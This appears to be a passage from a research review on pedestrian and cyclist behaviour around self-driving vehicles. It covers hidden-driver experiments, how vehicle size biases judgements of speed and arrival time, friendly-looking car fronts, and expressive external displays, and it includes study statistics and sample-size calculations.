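A car at 20 miles an hour covers 30 metres in just over three seconds. Many pedestrians will have decided whether to cross by then, before they could have seen the driver, let alone the driver's eyes. Yet 66 per cent of the participants said that they try to make eye contact when crossing. Before the test, 79 per cent believed that pedestrians could make eye contact through a windscreen, but only 53 per cent believed it afterwards. The researchers suspect that people see a car slow down after they have looked at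 it, and later attribute the slowing to eye contact.

Photographs can't reproduce a moving head or a car that stops a few metres away, but the Leeds experiment supports the same conclusion. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues removed the virtual car's windows so that reflections wouldn't hide the driver, but participants still couldn't make him out until the car was, on average, 34 metres away. With the longer gap, the car was about 46 metres away, so many people would have had to decide whether to cross before they could see him. With the shorter gap, it was about 29 metres away and most people could have seen him in time, but his presence still made no difference to whether they crossed.

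People can tell whether a car has a driver if it is slow, close and important to them. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024), 37 cyclists rode past a real Toyota Yaris at Delft University of Technology. The car approached at about 10 km/h and stopped 1.5 metres from the cycle path. On half the passes, a seat costume hid the driver. The researchers didn't mention this at first, and interviewed everyone after four passes. Eleven cyclists (30 per cent) said the car had sometimes had no driver. Another 19 talked about a driver without saying one had ever been missing, and seven didn't bring up a driver at all.

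Then the researchers asked the cyclists to call out whether they saw a driver. The cyclists were right in 127 of 136 passes (93 per cent). They looked at the car for 44 per cent of the ten seconds before passing it, up from 27 per cent, and slowed slightly more. Most could have noticed the empty seat from the start, but they had little reason to look for it without the instruction.

This experiment also shows that pedestrians who reported no driver in earlier hidden-driver studies may have seen an empty seat or just failed to see anyone. Berge and colleagues describe an earlier test in which 79 per cent of participants correctly reported that a car had no driver. When the car did have a visible driver, only 52 per cent noticed the driver, probably because of glare. Some of the Stanford interviewees who reported no driver may also have been unable to see one, although the car's stickers and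 sensors gave people a reason to look inside.

Some pedestrians don't look at the car at all. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) describes a public-road trial in which tinted glass concealed the driver. Only 45 of the 166 people who crossed paths with the vehicle (27 per cent) looked directly at it. Attention varies with the place and with how researchers define it. In *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), more than 90 per cent of observed crossings involved some sign of attention to traffic, usually a look towards the approaching vehicle, though people often look only to check how far away a vehicle is.

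If few people notice the empty seat, a field study can easily miss its effect. Suppose that 85 per cent of people cross when there is a driver, that 30 per cent notice when there isn't one, and that noticing makes a person 10 points less likely to cross. The overall crossing rate would fall by only 3 points, to 82 per cent. With the formula used earlier for the Sydney study, the number of pedestrians needed in each condition is:

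*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [0.85 × 0.15 + 0.82 × 0.18] / (0.85 − 0.82)² ≈ 2,400

Field studies as small as the Stanford one can show that most pedestrians manage to cross without seeing a driver, but they can't rule out an effect on the minority who notice that none is visible.

### Does the driver tell people what the car will do?

Without a visible driver, pedestrians may lose three things: information about what the car will do next, reassurance that someone has seen them, and a person to whom they owe some courtesy. Researchers often group these as "communication", but the evidence for each differs.

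Pedestrians seem to need the driver least for telling what a car will do, because they rely mainly on its movement, which they can see from further away. That would explain why crossing rates in Leeds followed the gap between the cars and why people at Stanford crossed normally on the first day, when the car stopped predictably. Rothenbücher and colleagues note that people have plenty of practice at crossing without seeing a driver, since they do it at night.

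A visible driver helps pedestrians when a car's movement is confusing. The two people who walked around the Stanford car looked for a driver only after it had behaved strangely. A driver could have waved them across or at least shown that he was watching. Berge and colleagues similarly suggest that people use a driver's signals when they need more information than the car's movement gives them. A self-driving car that moves clearly should therefore need little to replace those signals.

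### Does the driver reassure people?

The evidence that seeing a driver reassures pedestrians is stronger, at least when we measure what they feel. Participants in Leeds rated crossing as safest when the driver was looking ahead, and those in Gothenburg felt less safe with the automated vehicle. AlAdawy and colleagues describe another experiment in which many people said they wouldn't cross in front of a driverless car because nothing confirmed that it had seen them. Most were willing to cross if the driver made eye contact.

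Eye contact also changed decisions in the second online experiment by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, who edited pictures of an ordinary car so that the driver either looked at the cyclist or didn't. In three of the four scenes, 8 to 11 percentage points more people chose to keep pedalling when the driver looked at the cyclist. In the fourth, the driver was hard to see and his gaze had no such effect. The effect in the other three scenes was larger than the difference between a visible driver and blacked-out windows, which suggests that a driver reassures people mainly by looking at them.

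*Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a survey of 153 people about a fully driverless car, found the same need for confirmation. If the car had no external display, 41 per cent would wait for it to stop before crossing in front of it, and another 22 per cent would cross once they were sure it had detected them. The survey doesn't show how they would become sure, but they would probably watch for the car to slow down, which a further 22 per cent gave as their signal to cross.

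A missing driver can lower pedestrians' trust without making them less willing to cross. Uneasy pedestrians still need to cross, and they have good reason to go when a car is visibly braking. Their unease matters, though, because people who feel it several times a day may come to resent the vehicles.

### Does the driver make people more polite?

A driver is also someone to thank, apologise to or avoid holding up. Researchers have tested this role least, because experiments usually record whether people cross, not how they treat the driver. Ordinary traffic does include some courtesy. In *Agreeing to Cross*, pedestrians responded to something a driver had done with a nod or hand gesture in 15 per cent of cases, often to say thank you. In Sydney, people nodded, apologised and offered the driver baked goods.

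People might therefore treat an empty car worse, since nobody inside will be annoyed or grateful. Hidden-driver studies offer some support for this. Wang and colleagues mention one in which people deliberately blocked the car or swore at it, and others in which people tested its reactions or took photographs. However, the missing driver may not have been the cause, because the cars also looked new and strange.

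The absence of a driver can also make people more forgiving. The one person at Stanford who seemed upset when the car crept forward told interviewers that "if it were a person I'd have a really negative reaction towards them". The car bothered this person less because it was "a really interesting concept". People get angry with drivers because they assume the drivers could have behaved better, and they may not hold a machine to the same standard while it is new. If so, removing the driver could make pedestrians less rude as well as less polite. Which effect is larger could depend on whether people still find the car interesting.

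Hiding the Sydney driver on alternate weeks would test this, provided that the researchers counted thanks and apologies as well as insults and obstruction.

### A driver who isn't paying attention

An empty driver's seat is fairly clear evidence that no human is driving. If someone in that seat is looking at a phone, it is unclear whether the car is driving itself, in which case the person's inattention doesn't matter, or the person is driving without watching the road.

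In Leeds, the distracted driver got the worst ratings, with felt safety at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for the empty car. The researchers report that this difference was not significant, and with 20 people it is borderline at best. But the order makes sense, since people are familiar with the danger of distracted drivers and not with that of driverless cars. In a later hidden-driver study cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, pedestrians felt significantly less safe with a distracted driver than with an attentive one, unless the car had an external display. They also felt less safe when a tinted windscreen hid the driver.

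Lagström and Lundgren, whose work *To Walk or Not to Walk* (2017) summarises, were concerned that pedestrians who saw a "driver" reading or sleeping would assume the car wasn't about to move. That is a sensible assumption about an ordinary car, but with an automated one it could lead someone to step out just as the car sets off. An empty seat could also suggest that a car is parked, although pedestrians are less likely to make this mistake if the car is already rolling forward.

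*Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* reports an experiment on how pedestrians would like to use eye contact. Participants were less interested in communicating through eye contact with the person at the wheel when that person had less to do with the driving. Yet when deciding whether to cross, they were more inclined to check for eye contact if the car was automated. People seem to realise that a passive occupant can tell them little about what the car will do, but still want a human to have seen them.

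This makes the Delft results harder to interpret. In Bazilinskyy and colleagues' pictures of self-driving cars, the visible driver was looking down as if texting, while the driver of the ordinary car looked ahead and turned towards the cyclist. For the self-driving cars, the study therefore compared an empty seat with an inattentive driver. The empty seat might have made a larger difference if the driver had been attentive.

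### Real vehicles with a safety operator

A safety operator may look attentive, bored or busy with a screen, so having one aboard doesn't necessarily reassure pedestrians. Researchers could test this by running the same self-driving vehicle with and without an operator, but often they can't. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a field study at a crosswalk, explains that an empty driver's seat would be ideal but that technical or legal requirements sometimes rule it out. Its researchers kept a backup driver in the seat, hidden behind the sun visor, who did nothing during the trials. Their vehicle drove itself, unlike the Stanford car, but they had no condition with a visible operator.

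More recent work with real vehicles has had to make similar compromises. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), volunteers made 20 crossings in front of a vehicle that could let them pass or try to go first. A safety passenger sat in the vehicle, and the researchers limited its speed to 0.2 metres per second, far below walking pace. They told the volunteers that the passenger would abort the run if a volunteer was in danger, and that the volunteer would then count as "dead" and the crossing as failed. The volunteers therefore knew that a human was watching over them, a reassurance that a driverless car lacks.

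Robotaxi companies are better placed to make the comparison, because some of them run vehicles both with and without staff on board. If both kinds used the same streets, researchers could film the same crossings and compare how pedestrians behaved. They would have to match the vehicles for speed and braking, since companies may put operators in the cars that are testing new software. They would also need to interview pedestrians afterwards to find out who had noticed whether anyone was at the wheel.

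## Are pedestrians more at ease with a smaller vehicle?

The Sydney researchers suggested that people tolerated their car partly because it was small. People find small vehicles less threatening than large ones, and in some experiments they were slightly more willing to cross in front of a small self-driving vehicle, but whether the vehicle was slowing down mattered far more to them. Most of this evidence concerns cars, buses and trucks, and very little concerns vehicles as small as the Sydney car.

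Vehicle size could affect pedestrians in two ways. They might misjudge how fast a large vehicle is going or how soon it will arrive. Or they might judge both correctly and still keep their distance, because a truck would hurt them more than a small car.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Petzoldt (2016), in *Size speed bias or size arrival effect*, describes two errors people make about large objects. One, the size-arrival effect, is the tendency to think a larger object will arrive sooner than a smaller one that is the same number of seconds away. DeLucia described it in 1991 for simple geometric shapes, and others later found it with vehicles. In one driving-simulator study, people watched motorcycles, cars and vans approach and disappear, then indicated when each would have reached them. They expected larger vehicles to arrive sooner. A pedestrian who makes this error will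 wait for a longer gap in front of a bus than in front of a car.

The size-speed bias is the tendency to see a larger object as moving more slowly. Leibowitz proposed it in 1985 as a cause of crashes at railway crossings, citing large aircraft at an airport, which seem slower than small ones at about the same speed. When Clark and colleagues tested the idea with virtual vehicles, a train had to travel at between 85 and 93 km/h to look as fast as a car at 80. This error should make people bolder in front of large vehicles.

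The viewing angle may explain why researchers have found both the size-arrival effect and the speed illusion. According to *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, studies of the size-arrival effect usually show the object from the front, so people see it grow. From an angle, people also see the vehicle's side, and they tend to look further back along a long vehicle than a short one. Those parts are further away, so they move across the view more slowly. When researchers used small dots to draw people's eyes to the front of the objects, the speed illusion disappeared.

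Even without these biases, people at the roadside are poor judges of speed. In *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, observers could tell two vehicles' speeds apart only when they differed by about 18 km/h. For arrival times, the difference had to be about 0.74 seconds.

### Why a wide vehicle seems to arrive sooner

A vehicle of width *S* at distance *D* fills an angle of about *S*/*D* in a pedestrian's view. If it approaches at speed *v*, that angle grows at a rate of about

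expansion rate ≈ *Sv*/*D*²

Suppose that someone at the kerb steps back as soon as this rate passes 0.003 radians per second, or about a sixth of a degree per second. The threshold is only an illustration. The person will then step back when the vehicle is at a distance of √(*Sv*/0.003). At 50 km/h, which is 13.9 metres per second, this gives:

| Width of vehicle | Distance at which the person steps back | Time until the vehicle arrives |
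|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 75 m | 5.4 s |
| 1.8 m | 91 m | 6.6 s |
| 2.5 m | 108 m | 7.7 s |

The person gives up on crossing when the widest vehicle is 33 metres farther away than the narrowest would be, although all three travel at the same speed. The true arrival time is *D*/*v*, which doesn't depend on width, so at 75 metres each vehicle is 5.4 seconds away.

In principle, people could avoid the error by dividing the angle by the rate at which it grows. Dividing *S*/*D* by *Sv*/*D*² gives *D*/*v*, the time until the vehicle arrives, because the width cancels out. The size-arrival effect suggests that people don't rely on this ratio alone.

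The same rule could explain why, in the Dutch experiment described earlier, more people crossed in front of the faster vehicle. At 30 km/h, our pedestrian would step back from the 1.8-metre vehicle when it was 71 metres and 8.5 seconds away. At 50 km/h, they would step back when it was farther away but only 6.6 seconds from reaching them. In an experiment by Tian and colleagues, reported in *Wait or cross?*, 60 people also accepted shorter time gaps at higher speeds. A model based on this kind of visual expansion largely explained why.

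### Petzoldt's attempts to reconcile the two errors

If both errors are real, it is unclear which one should affect crossing. Petzoldt tested them together by showing 39 students pairs of one-second clips, one of a car and the other of a truck or a train. The students judged which vehicle was faster in one part of the experiment and which would arrive first in the other. Petzoldt then calculated the point at which each student was equally likely to choose either vehicle.

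The results supported only the size-speed bias. Both the truck and the train had to travel much faster than the car to seem equally fast. The truck also seemed to arrive later than a car that was the same number of seconds away, which is the reverse of the size-arrival effect. Judgements of the train's arrival showed no clear bias.

Petzoldt suggested that the students' partial view of the vehicles' sides had overridden the size-arrival effect, but acknowledged a weakness in this explanation. The truck was much shorter than the train, so the students should have looked less far back along it and misjudged its speed less, but the speed bias was about as large for both. The experiment did not track where the students looked.

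The result also fits badly with behaviour in traffic, where people generally leave longer gaps in front of larger vehicles. If they see trucks as slower and later to arrive, they should leave shorter ones. Petzoldt concluded that perceived speed and arrival time may play only a minor part, and that people may also consider the "expected cost of an accident", a phrase from earlier research on pedestrians. A collision with a bus does more harm than one with a rickshaw, so it makes sense to allow the bus more room.

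In a second experiment, reported in *Time to Arrival Estimates, (Pedestrian) Gap Acceptance and the Size Arrival Effect*, Petzoldt, Hoang-Sen Ngoc and Bogda showed 27 students clips of a truck, a bus, a van, two cars and a motorcycle approaching at 30 or 50 km/h, as seen by a pedestrian. The students watched each clip twice, once to estimate when the vehicle would arrive and once to say whether they would cross.

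This time the size-arrival effect appeared. Students generally expected larger vehicles to arrive sooner and wanted longer gaps to cross in front of them. At 30 km/h, the average correlation with the vehicle's size was 0.61 for arrival estimates and 0.44 for accepted gaps. At 50 km/h, the figures were 0.40 and 0.34. The true effect on gaps may be larger, because the researchers had to leave out six students who refused every gap in front of the truck or the bus. These students were probably the most worried by large vehicles.

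The motorcycle was by far the smallest vehicle, but at 50 km/h students wanted a longer gap in front of it than in front of either car. They also rated it as more dangerous and threatening than every vehicle except the truck. Perceived threat therefore seems to matter as well as size, but the experiment can't separate the two for the other vehicles, because the larger ones were also more threatening. We also can't tell why the size-arrival effect appeared in this experiment and not in the first, since the speeds, clip lengths and tasks all differed.

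### Self-driving vehicles of different sizes

These vehicles were not self-driving, and few researchers have repeated the comparison with self-driving ones. Only three of the 31 virtual-reality experiments that Tran and colleagues reviewed varied vehicle size. One found no effect on crossing, but it had few participants. Another found that size affected how well people understood messages on the vehicle's external display, possibly because they needed longer to work out what a large vehicle would do.

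In the third study, 28 people wore headsets that placed them beside a virtual street in Germany. Automated vehicles came round a corner at 50 km/h, and participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. The vehicles were a tiny Smart Fortwo, a BMW Z4 sports car and a large Ford F-150 pickup. Some stopped for the pedestrian and others drove past.

When the vehicle didn't stop, people felt safe for 20.3 per cent of its final 50 metres if it was the Smart, 18.8 per cent if it was the BMW and 15.5 per cent if it was the Ford pickup. The pickup differed significantly from both cars, but the cars did not differ significantly from each other. Size explained 22 per cent of the variation left after setting aside stable differences between people and the effects of the displays. That is conventionally a large effect, but it was tiny in practice. The vehicles covered those 50 metres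 in 3.6 seconds, so people felt safe for only 0.17 seconds longer in front of the Smart than in front of the Ford.

When the vehicle stopped, the difference almost vanished, with 73.7 per cent for the Smart and 72.2 per cent for the Ford. The main statistical test found no significant effect of size, and a second test, for a steady trend, was only just significant (p = 0.048). An external display made more difference, raising the share from 65 to about 75 per cent. But participants never crossed, and all three vehicles made the same driving sound, so people couldn't hear the difference between a small car and a pickup.

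Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, compared a small car with a city bus. Their 149 participants watched 12 online clips of the vehicles approaching through a shared space, then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The vehicle braked in half of the clips and continued at 30 km/h in the other half.

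| | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to cross | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Threatening | 2.77 | 3.99 |
| Dangerous | 2.79 | 3.81 |

People clearly found the bus more threatening, yet they were only 0.14 points less willing to cross in front of it. This difference was statistically significant, but braking changed willingness by 2.13 points, about 15 times as much. Size had no significant effect on trust or perceived safety.

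The wording of the questions may partly explain those two null results. To measure trust, Lau and colleagues asked whether the vehicle would stop. People have no obvious reason to expect a self-driving bus to stop less reliably than a self-driving car, and they can find a bus intimidating even if they believe it will stop. To measure safety, they asked whether the vehicle's behaviour had made participants safer, and both vehicles behaved the same way.

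The clips may also have limited how much size could influence crossing. Each ended with the vehicle 11 metres away, when a braking vehicle had slowed to 2 km/h and one that wasn't braking was just over a second from the pedestrian. Size seems more likely to matter when the gap is long enough to tempt people to cross but not obviously safe.

The same research group got a different result in Lau, Jipp and Oehl, *One Solution Fits all*, an online experiment with 155 people. Participants felt safer with an automated car than with an automated bus and responded to it more positively. A later virtual-reality experiment, Lau, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024), *Matching vs. Mismatching Signals of External Human-Machine Interface and Vehicle Kinematics*, found that people felt more aroused (worked up, whether alarmed or excited) when a large vehicle gave way than when a small one did. For both sizes, people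 set off earlier when a changing light display signalled that the vehicle would stop. When the display contradicted the vehicle's movement, they tended to go by the movement.

### Automated trucks

Trucks are a stronger test because they are much larger than cars. In *Wait or cross?*, 603 people in China watched a video from a pedestrian's viewpoint in which nine automated trucks drove past at 20 km/h. Each truck was 9.5 metres long and 4.1 metres high. The gaps between them grew from 2 to 9 seconds, and participants pressed a button when they would cross. On average, they accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds, and only about one in ten accepted 3 seconds or less.

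The researchers compared this with an average of 4.00 seconds in another team's experiment with automated vehicles and attributed the difference to the trucks' size, weight and limited manoeuvrability. That is plausible, but their own experiment included no cars. The other team's 48 participants wore headsets and crossed at a marked crosswalk, whereas participants in the truck experiment watched a video of a road without one. Each gap was also longer than the last, so anyone who hesitated ended up with a longer one.

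How the researchers measured gaps could also matter. They call them "headways", which usually means the time from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next. If so, each truck took up 1.7 seconds of the headway as it passed, leaving an average clear gap of only about 3.6 seconds.

The study is more informative about why people waited. Those who saw crossing as riskier accepted longer gaps (a standardised coefficient of 0.49). Trust in automated trucks was linked to the gap only indirectly, because people with more trust saw less risk. This fits the idea that large vehicles make people cautious because a collision with one seems worse, though the study can't show that size caused the perceived risk.

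Che, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports*, put 33 people in a virtual container port where small or large automated trucks drove past in convoys. People waited longer and accepted longer gaps when the trucks were large. However, the researchers also varied the weather, the time of day, obstructions to the view and time pressure. They tested all five factors in only eight scenes, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from particular combinations of the other conditions.

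### Feeling safer and being safer

Caution around large vehicles is reasonable. Che and colleagues cite reviews in which pedestrians were 40 to 50 per cent more likely to die if a heavy vehicle hit them than if a car did. A smaller vehicle should do less harm in a collision at the same speed. But if people step out later because the vehicle is smaller, a collision could become more likely.

In the earlier calculation, suppose that the person at the kerb needs four seconds to cross and sets off at the last moment the rule allows. Although the 1.2-metre-wide vehicle feels safer, they would reach the other side only 1.4 seconds before it arrived if it didn't slow down, compared with 3.7 seconds for the 2.5-metre-wide vehicle.

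Something similar happens in ordinary traffic. Kadali and Vedagiri measured 5,890 of these safety margins in videos of unprotected crosswalks. The average was 3.50 seconds for trucks, 3.04 for cars, 2.69 for three-wheeled passenger carts and 2.06 for two-wheelers.

Whether small vehicles are safer overall depends on which of these two effects is larger, and none of the experiments on self-driving vehicles measured both. A vehicle that reliably brakes for pedestrians could make up for the shorter gaps, as long as people leave it enough room to stop. Its designers shouldn't assume that pedestrians who feel at ease around it are keeping a safe distance.

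### Vehicles smaller than a car

We know least about vehicles like the Sydney car. Only one of the 31 experiments that Tran and colleagues reviewed included a one-person pod. In the German experiment, people did not feel significantly safer with the Smart than with the BMW, so making a car even smaller may bring little benefit. But Lau and colleagues mention a comparison in which people felt safer with a tiny Renault Twizy than with a BMW saloon, partly because they thought they could more easily get out of its way.

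Findings about cars and trucks may not apply to very small vehicles, which differ in more than size. The motorcycle in Petzoldt and colleagues' experiment was small but threatening, perhaps because people associated it with speed or with the way motorcyclists ride. A slow pod doesn't have those associations, and its appearance may also matter, but in one virtual-reality experiment a friendly or dominant look affected crossing only when the car was relatively large.

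Errors of perception probably don't explain why people were polite to the Sydney car. At the car's speed of 7.6 km/h, our pedestrian would step back from a 1.2-metre vehicle when it was 14 seconds away and from a 2.5-metre one when it was 20 seconds away, ample time either way. If the car's size helped, it was probably because the car looked unlikely to hurt anyone.

Even that would explain only why people felt comfortable. None of these experiments recorded whether people insulted or obstructed a vehicle. A less threatening vehicle won't necessarily get better treatment, because people who aren't afraid of it have less reason to stay out of its way, even if they may also have less reason to resent it.

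## Does a friendly-looking vehicle get a friendlier reaction?

There is little evidence that people treat a vehicle better because it looks friendly, although the Sydney researchers suggested that this was partly why people were polite to their car. People do see faces in car fronts and largely agree about which ones look friendly, and a smile or expressive eyes can make a vehicle seem more sociable. But in experiments, a friendly front has barely changed how people cross the road.

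### Why people see faces in cars

Klatt, Chesham and Lobmaier (2016), in *Putting Up a Big Front*, trace the habit of seeing faces in objects to how people detect other living things. Overlooking a person or an animal can be dangerous, while mistaking an object for one does little harm, so human perception errs towards seeing faces. They describe an eye-tracking study in which Windhager and colleagues showed people a face beside a car front and asked them to compare particular features. About 90 per cent saw facial features in the car. They looked mainly at the grille for the nose and at the side mirrors for the ears. They treated the headlights as eyes and kept looking at them even when asked about another feature.

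The task shows that people can find a face in a car when told to look for a nose or ears, but not whether they notice one while waiting at the kerb. However, brain recordings show similar responses to car fronts and human faces, which suggests that the instructions aren't the only reason people see the resemblance.

The grille matters most for a friendly look. Landwehr, McGill and Herrmann had professional designers alter the headlights and grilles in pictures of cars. An upturned grille, like a smile, made a car look friendlier whatever its headlights. The cars that looked most aggressive had both slanted headlights and a downturned grille.

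In another study by Windhager and colleagues, people rated 38 car models on 19 traits. A single dimension, which the researchers called "power", accounted for 83 per cent of the variation. Cars that scored high on it looked adult, dominant, arrogant, angry, masculine and hostile. The researchers later found much the same pattern in Ethiopia.

If one dimension explains nearly everything, a car that looks friendlier will usually look weaker too. Klatt and colleagues had 44 people rate the eight cars in their experiment. The friendly cars seemed more agreeable than the dominant ones, but also more childlike, sad and afraid. A friendly front could therefore make people kinder to a vehicle or more inclined to take advantage of it.

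### Friendly and dominant cars in virtual reality

Klatt and colleagues tested whether these impressions affect crossing. They put 60 people aged 20 to 31 in a headset at a virtual zebra crossing, where each participant walked back and forth between the pavement and a traffic island. The cars appeared one at a time from 100 metres away, approached at 50 km/h and never stopped. Participants knew this, and their task was to set off at the last moment they considered safe. The eight cars were existing models:

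| | Dominant look | Friendly look |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | BMW 6 Series, Alfa Romeo 147 | Toyota Prius, VW New Beetle |
| Smaller | Mercedes SLK, Chrysler Crossfire | Nissan Micra, Kia Picanto |

All were light grey and made the same engine sound.

Overall, a car's look made no difference to when people set off (p = 0.60). It mattered only among the larger cars, where people waited until a friendly-looking car was closer before setting off (p = 0.029). This effect is small by the usual convention, at about 0.3 standard deviations. It is also a little uncertain, because the researchers excluded four participants from the main analysis after technical problems but seem to have included all 60 in this follow-up test.

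Size had a small effect of its own. People set off 4.72 seconds after a larger car appeared and 4.80 seconds after a smaller one. The car travelled 1.1 metres in the extra 0.08 seconds.

Misjudged speed can't explain the effect of a friendly look. In a second task, participants estimated that the friendly cars were going slightly faster than the dominant ones (45.7 versus 44.7 km/h), which should have made them set off sooner.

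Klatt and colleagues suggest that the smaller cars' fronts were too small to make an impression, since the cars were 33.7 metres away on average when people set off. This isn't very convincing, because the smaller and larger cars would have looked similar in size. At that distance, a car 1.8 metres wide fills about 3.1 degrees of a person's view, and one 1.6 metres wide fills 2.7 degrees. Either front would have been roughly 70 to 80 pixels across in this headset. People had already watched the same cars drive past, so they may have recognised them rather than read their expressions.

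People may also have been thinking about the drivers. Klatt and colleagues cite an observational study at a real zebra crossing, in which nearly half the drivers of the most expensive cars cut off a waiting pedestrian and none of the drivers of the cheapest cars did. Someone who expects this will leave a large BMW more room, whatever its grille looks like. If so, the effect should shrink or disappear when a car has no driver. The study also used only two models of each kind, so people may have been reacting to something else about the Prius or the New Beetle.

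The researchers conclude that large, dominant-looking vehicles may cause fewer accidents, because pedestrians keep further away from them. The differences were tiny, but participants typically reached the other side only about 0.7 seconds before the car arrived, so a tenth of a second would be a noticeable part of that margin. Outside an experiment, few people deliberately cross with so little time to spare.

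### Google's cute car and the Renault Twizy

Companies have made opposite choices about how a self-driving car should look. Google designed its 2014 prototype to look cute, with headlights like wide eyes and a camera like a button nose, so that pedestrians would see it as harmless and slow. Volvo made its first test cars look like any others, to avoid provoking other road users into bullying them. In 2021, Honda presented a concept for 2040 with an animated face and the character of a "playful puppy", according to *How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians?*

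The experiment that the Sydney researchers cited when discussing their car's looks gives some support to Volvo's approach. In an early report on it, *The Impact of Vehicle Appearance and Vehicle Behavior on Pedestrian Interaction*, Dey, Martens and colleagues (2017) describe asking more than 100 people to rate photographs of ten cars. From the ratings, they chose the Renault Twizy, a tiny electric car, as friendly and futuristic, and the BMW 3 Series as aggressive and ordinary.

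Sixty participants then watched clips of the two cars on an empty road. Each car either kept going at 50 km/h or braked to a stop, and each clip ended when the car was between 45 and 1.5 metres away. Participants indicated how willing they were to cross. One group saw a driver in a high-visibility jacket, while the other saw cars that looked driverless because a seat costume hid the driver.

In the full results, Dey and colleagues found that people relied mainly on whether the car was braking. Whether they thought it was automated made no significant difference. They responded differently to the two cars only at certain distances, when the cars' movement did not yet make clear what they would do. At those distances, people had less confidence in the futuristic-looking car.

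This result doesn't fit well with the idea that a small, unusual vehicle reassures people. The Twizy was smaller and friendlier-looking than the other car, so it should have had an advantage if either quality reassures pedestrians. Perhaps it did, but its strangeness outweighed that advantage, or perhaps neither quality helped. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the cars differed in size, friendliness and novelty.

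People's interview answers point the other way. Among the first 44 participants, 57 per cent of those who saw a driver and 70 per cent of those who didn't said the car's appearance had mattered, but they mostly meant its size, since they could get out of a small car's way more quickly. Comments like these may be the source of Lau and colleagues' report that people felt safer with a Twizy than with a BMW. Leaving size aside, about three-quarters or more of each group said the car's looks had played no part in their decisions. However, people aren't always aware of what influences them, and these interviews took place before the researchers had analysed the crossing decisions.

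The Sydney car was small and odd-looking, like the Twizy, but it moved slowly enough for people to look it over. An unfamiliar shape may make people curious at that speed and cautious at 50 km/h, when they have only a few seconds to work out what the vehicle will do.

### A smiling car in Nottingham

Designers can also add a friendly expression to an ordinary car. In *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a researcher dressed as a car seat drove a Nissan Leaf around the University of Nottingham campus and gave way to every pedestrian who wanted to cross. A second researcher sat in the back like a passenger and controlled panels of lights on the bonnet and above the windscreen.

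The researchers compared three displays with no display at all. The first was a cartoon face whose eyes moved from side to side until they appeared to find a pedestrian. The face then smiled, and a speech bubble read "I am giving way". The second showed a picture of a car and the words "giving way". The third was an abstract eye, a light that moved along a strip above the windscreen and then blinked.

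Large and colleagues filmed 520 pedestrians and received 64 survey responses. Of the respondents, 33 believed the car was driving itself and 20 weren't sure.

| | Face | Car picture | Abstract eye | No display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians filmed | 276 | 71 | 74 | 99 |
| Average look at the car | 2.9 s | 2.3 s | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Made a hand gesture | 9% | 18% | 22% | 9% |
| Felt sure what the display meant | 15 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 4 of 18 | – |
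| Trusted the message | 12 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 5 of 18 | – |
| Liking (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | – |

The researchers write that the face got the highest ratings for clarity, confidence and trust, but in their own counts it led only on clarity, by one person. People also liked the face best, but the differences were not significant. The abstract eye clearly did worst, and 15 of the 18 people who rated it found it unclear.

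The fairest comparison is between the face and the car picture, because both appeared on the bonnet with words. The abstract eye sat higher up and had no words. Its poor results don't show that a face is necessary, because people may just have needed the words "giving way".

Most of the hand gestures were to say thank you, so the friendly face should have received more of them if it brings out friendly behaviour. But people gestured no more often to the face than to the car without a display, and about twice as often to the other two displays. However, the four conditions were not equally busy, so this doesn't show that the face put people off. In about 32 minutes of filming per condition, nearly four times as many people crossed in front of the face as in front of the car picture. In a crowd, some people may not have waved because someone else already had.

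Crowding may also explain why people took longer to cross when the vehicle showed the face (8.5 seconds) than when it had no display (7.6 seconds). Large and colleagues attributed the difference to curiosity, which is plausible because some people stopped to take photographs.

Otherwise, people crossed in much the same way whatever the car displayed. In every condition, more than 80 per cent kept up their pace, and only four people crossed behind the car. Many had decided before the display could influence them. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 noticed the display before deciding and 10 said it had affected their decision.

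The researchers did see people smile and laugh at the face, and one respondent called it "a friendly give way!" But they did not count the smiles, so we can't tell whether there were more than usual. In Sydney, people smiled in 9 per cent of interactions with a car that had no face on it. Suppose a display raised this to 15 per cent. With the formula used earlier, the number of interactions needed in each condition would be:

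*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [0.09 × 0.91 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.15 − 0.09)² ≈ 457

The Nottingham team filmed more people than this in total, but only 99 of them met the car without a display.

### Headlights that show emotions

*My Eyes Speak* (2023) describes a display that turns the headlight area into a pair of expressive eyes. The researchers developed it with help from 12 experts in focus groups, then showed videos of it to 106 people online. Emotional expressions made the vehicle seem more socially skilled. *i-EyFuze*, a paper on another eye-shaped display, describes the *My Eyes Speak* design as making vehicles seem less threatening and more acceptable.

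The main reason to care about sociability is earlier research on robots, which suggests that people more readily accept a robot in public if it seems sociable. The same may be true of vehicles, but most robots are much lighter and don't compete with pedestrians for the road.

In *The Role of Emotional Expressions by Autonomous Agents in Road-Sharing*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) animated four scenes of what such eyes might do in particular situations. They showed the scenes to 106 people as online videos and to 24 others in virtual reality. After each scene, participants chose the vehicle's emotion from a list of six. The last two columns give the share who chose the intended emotion.

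| Scene | Intended emotion | Online | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian lets the vehicle go first | Happiness | 100% | 96% |
| Two people chatting block its way without noticing | Sadness | 60% | 92% |
| Someone blocks it on purpose | Anger | 92% | 96% |
| A skateboarder rushes out in front of it | Fear | 75% | 67% |

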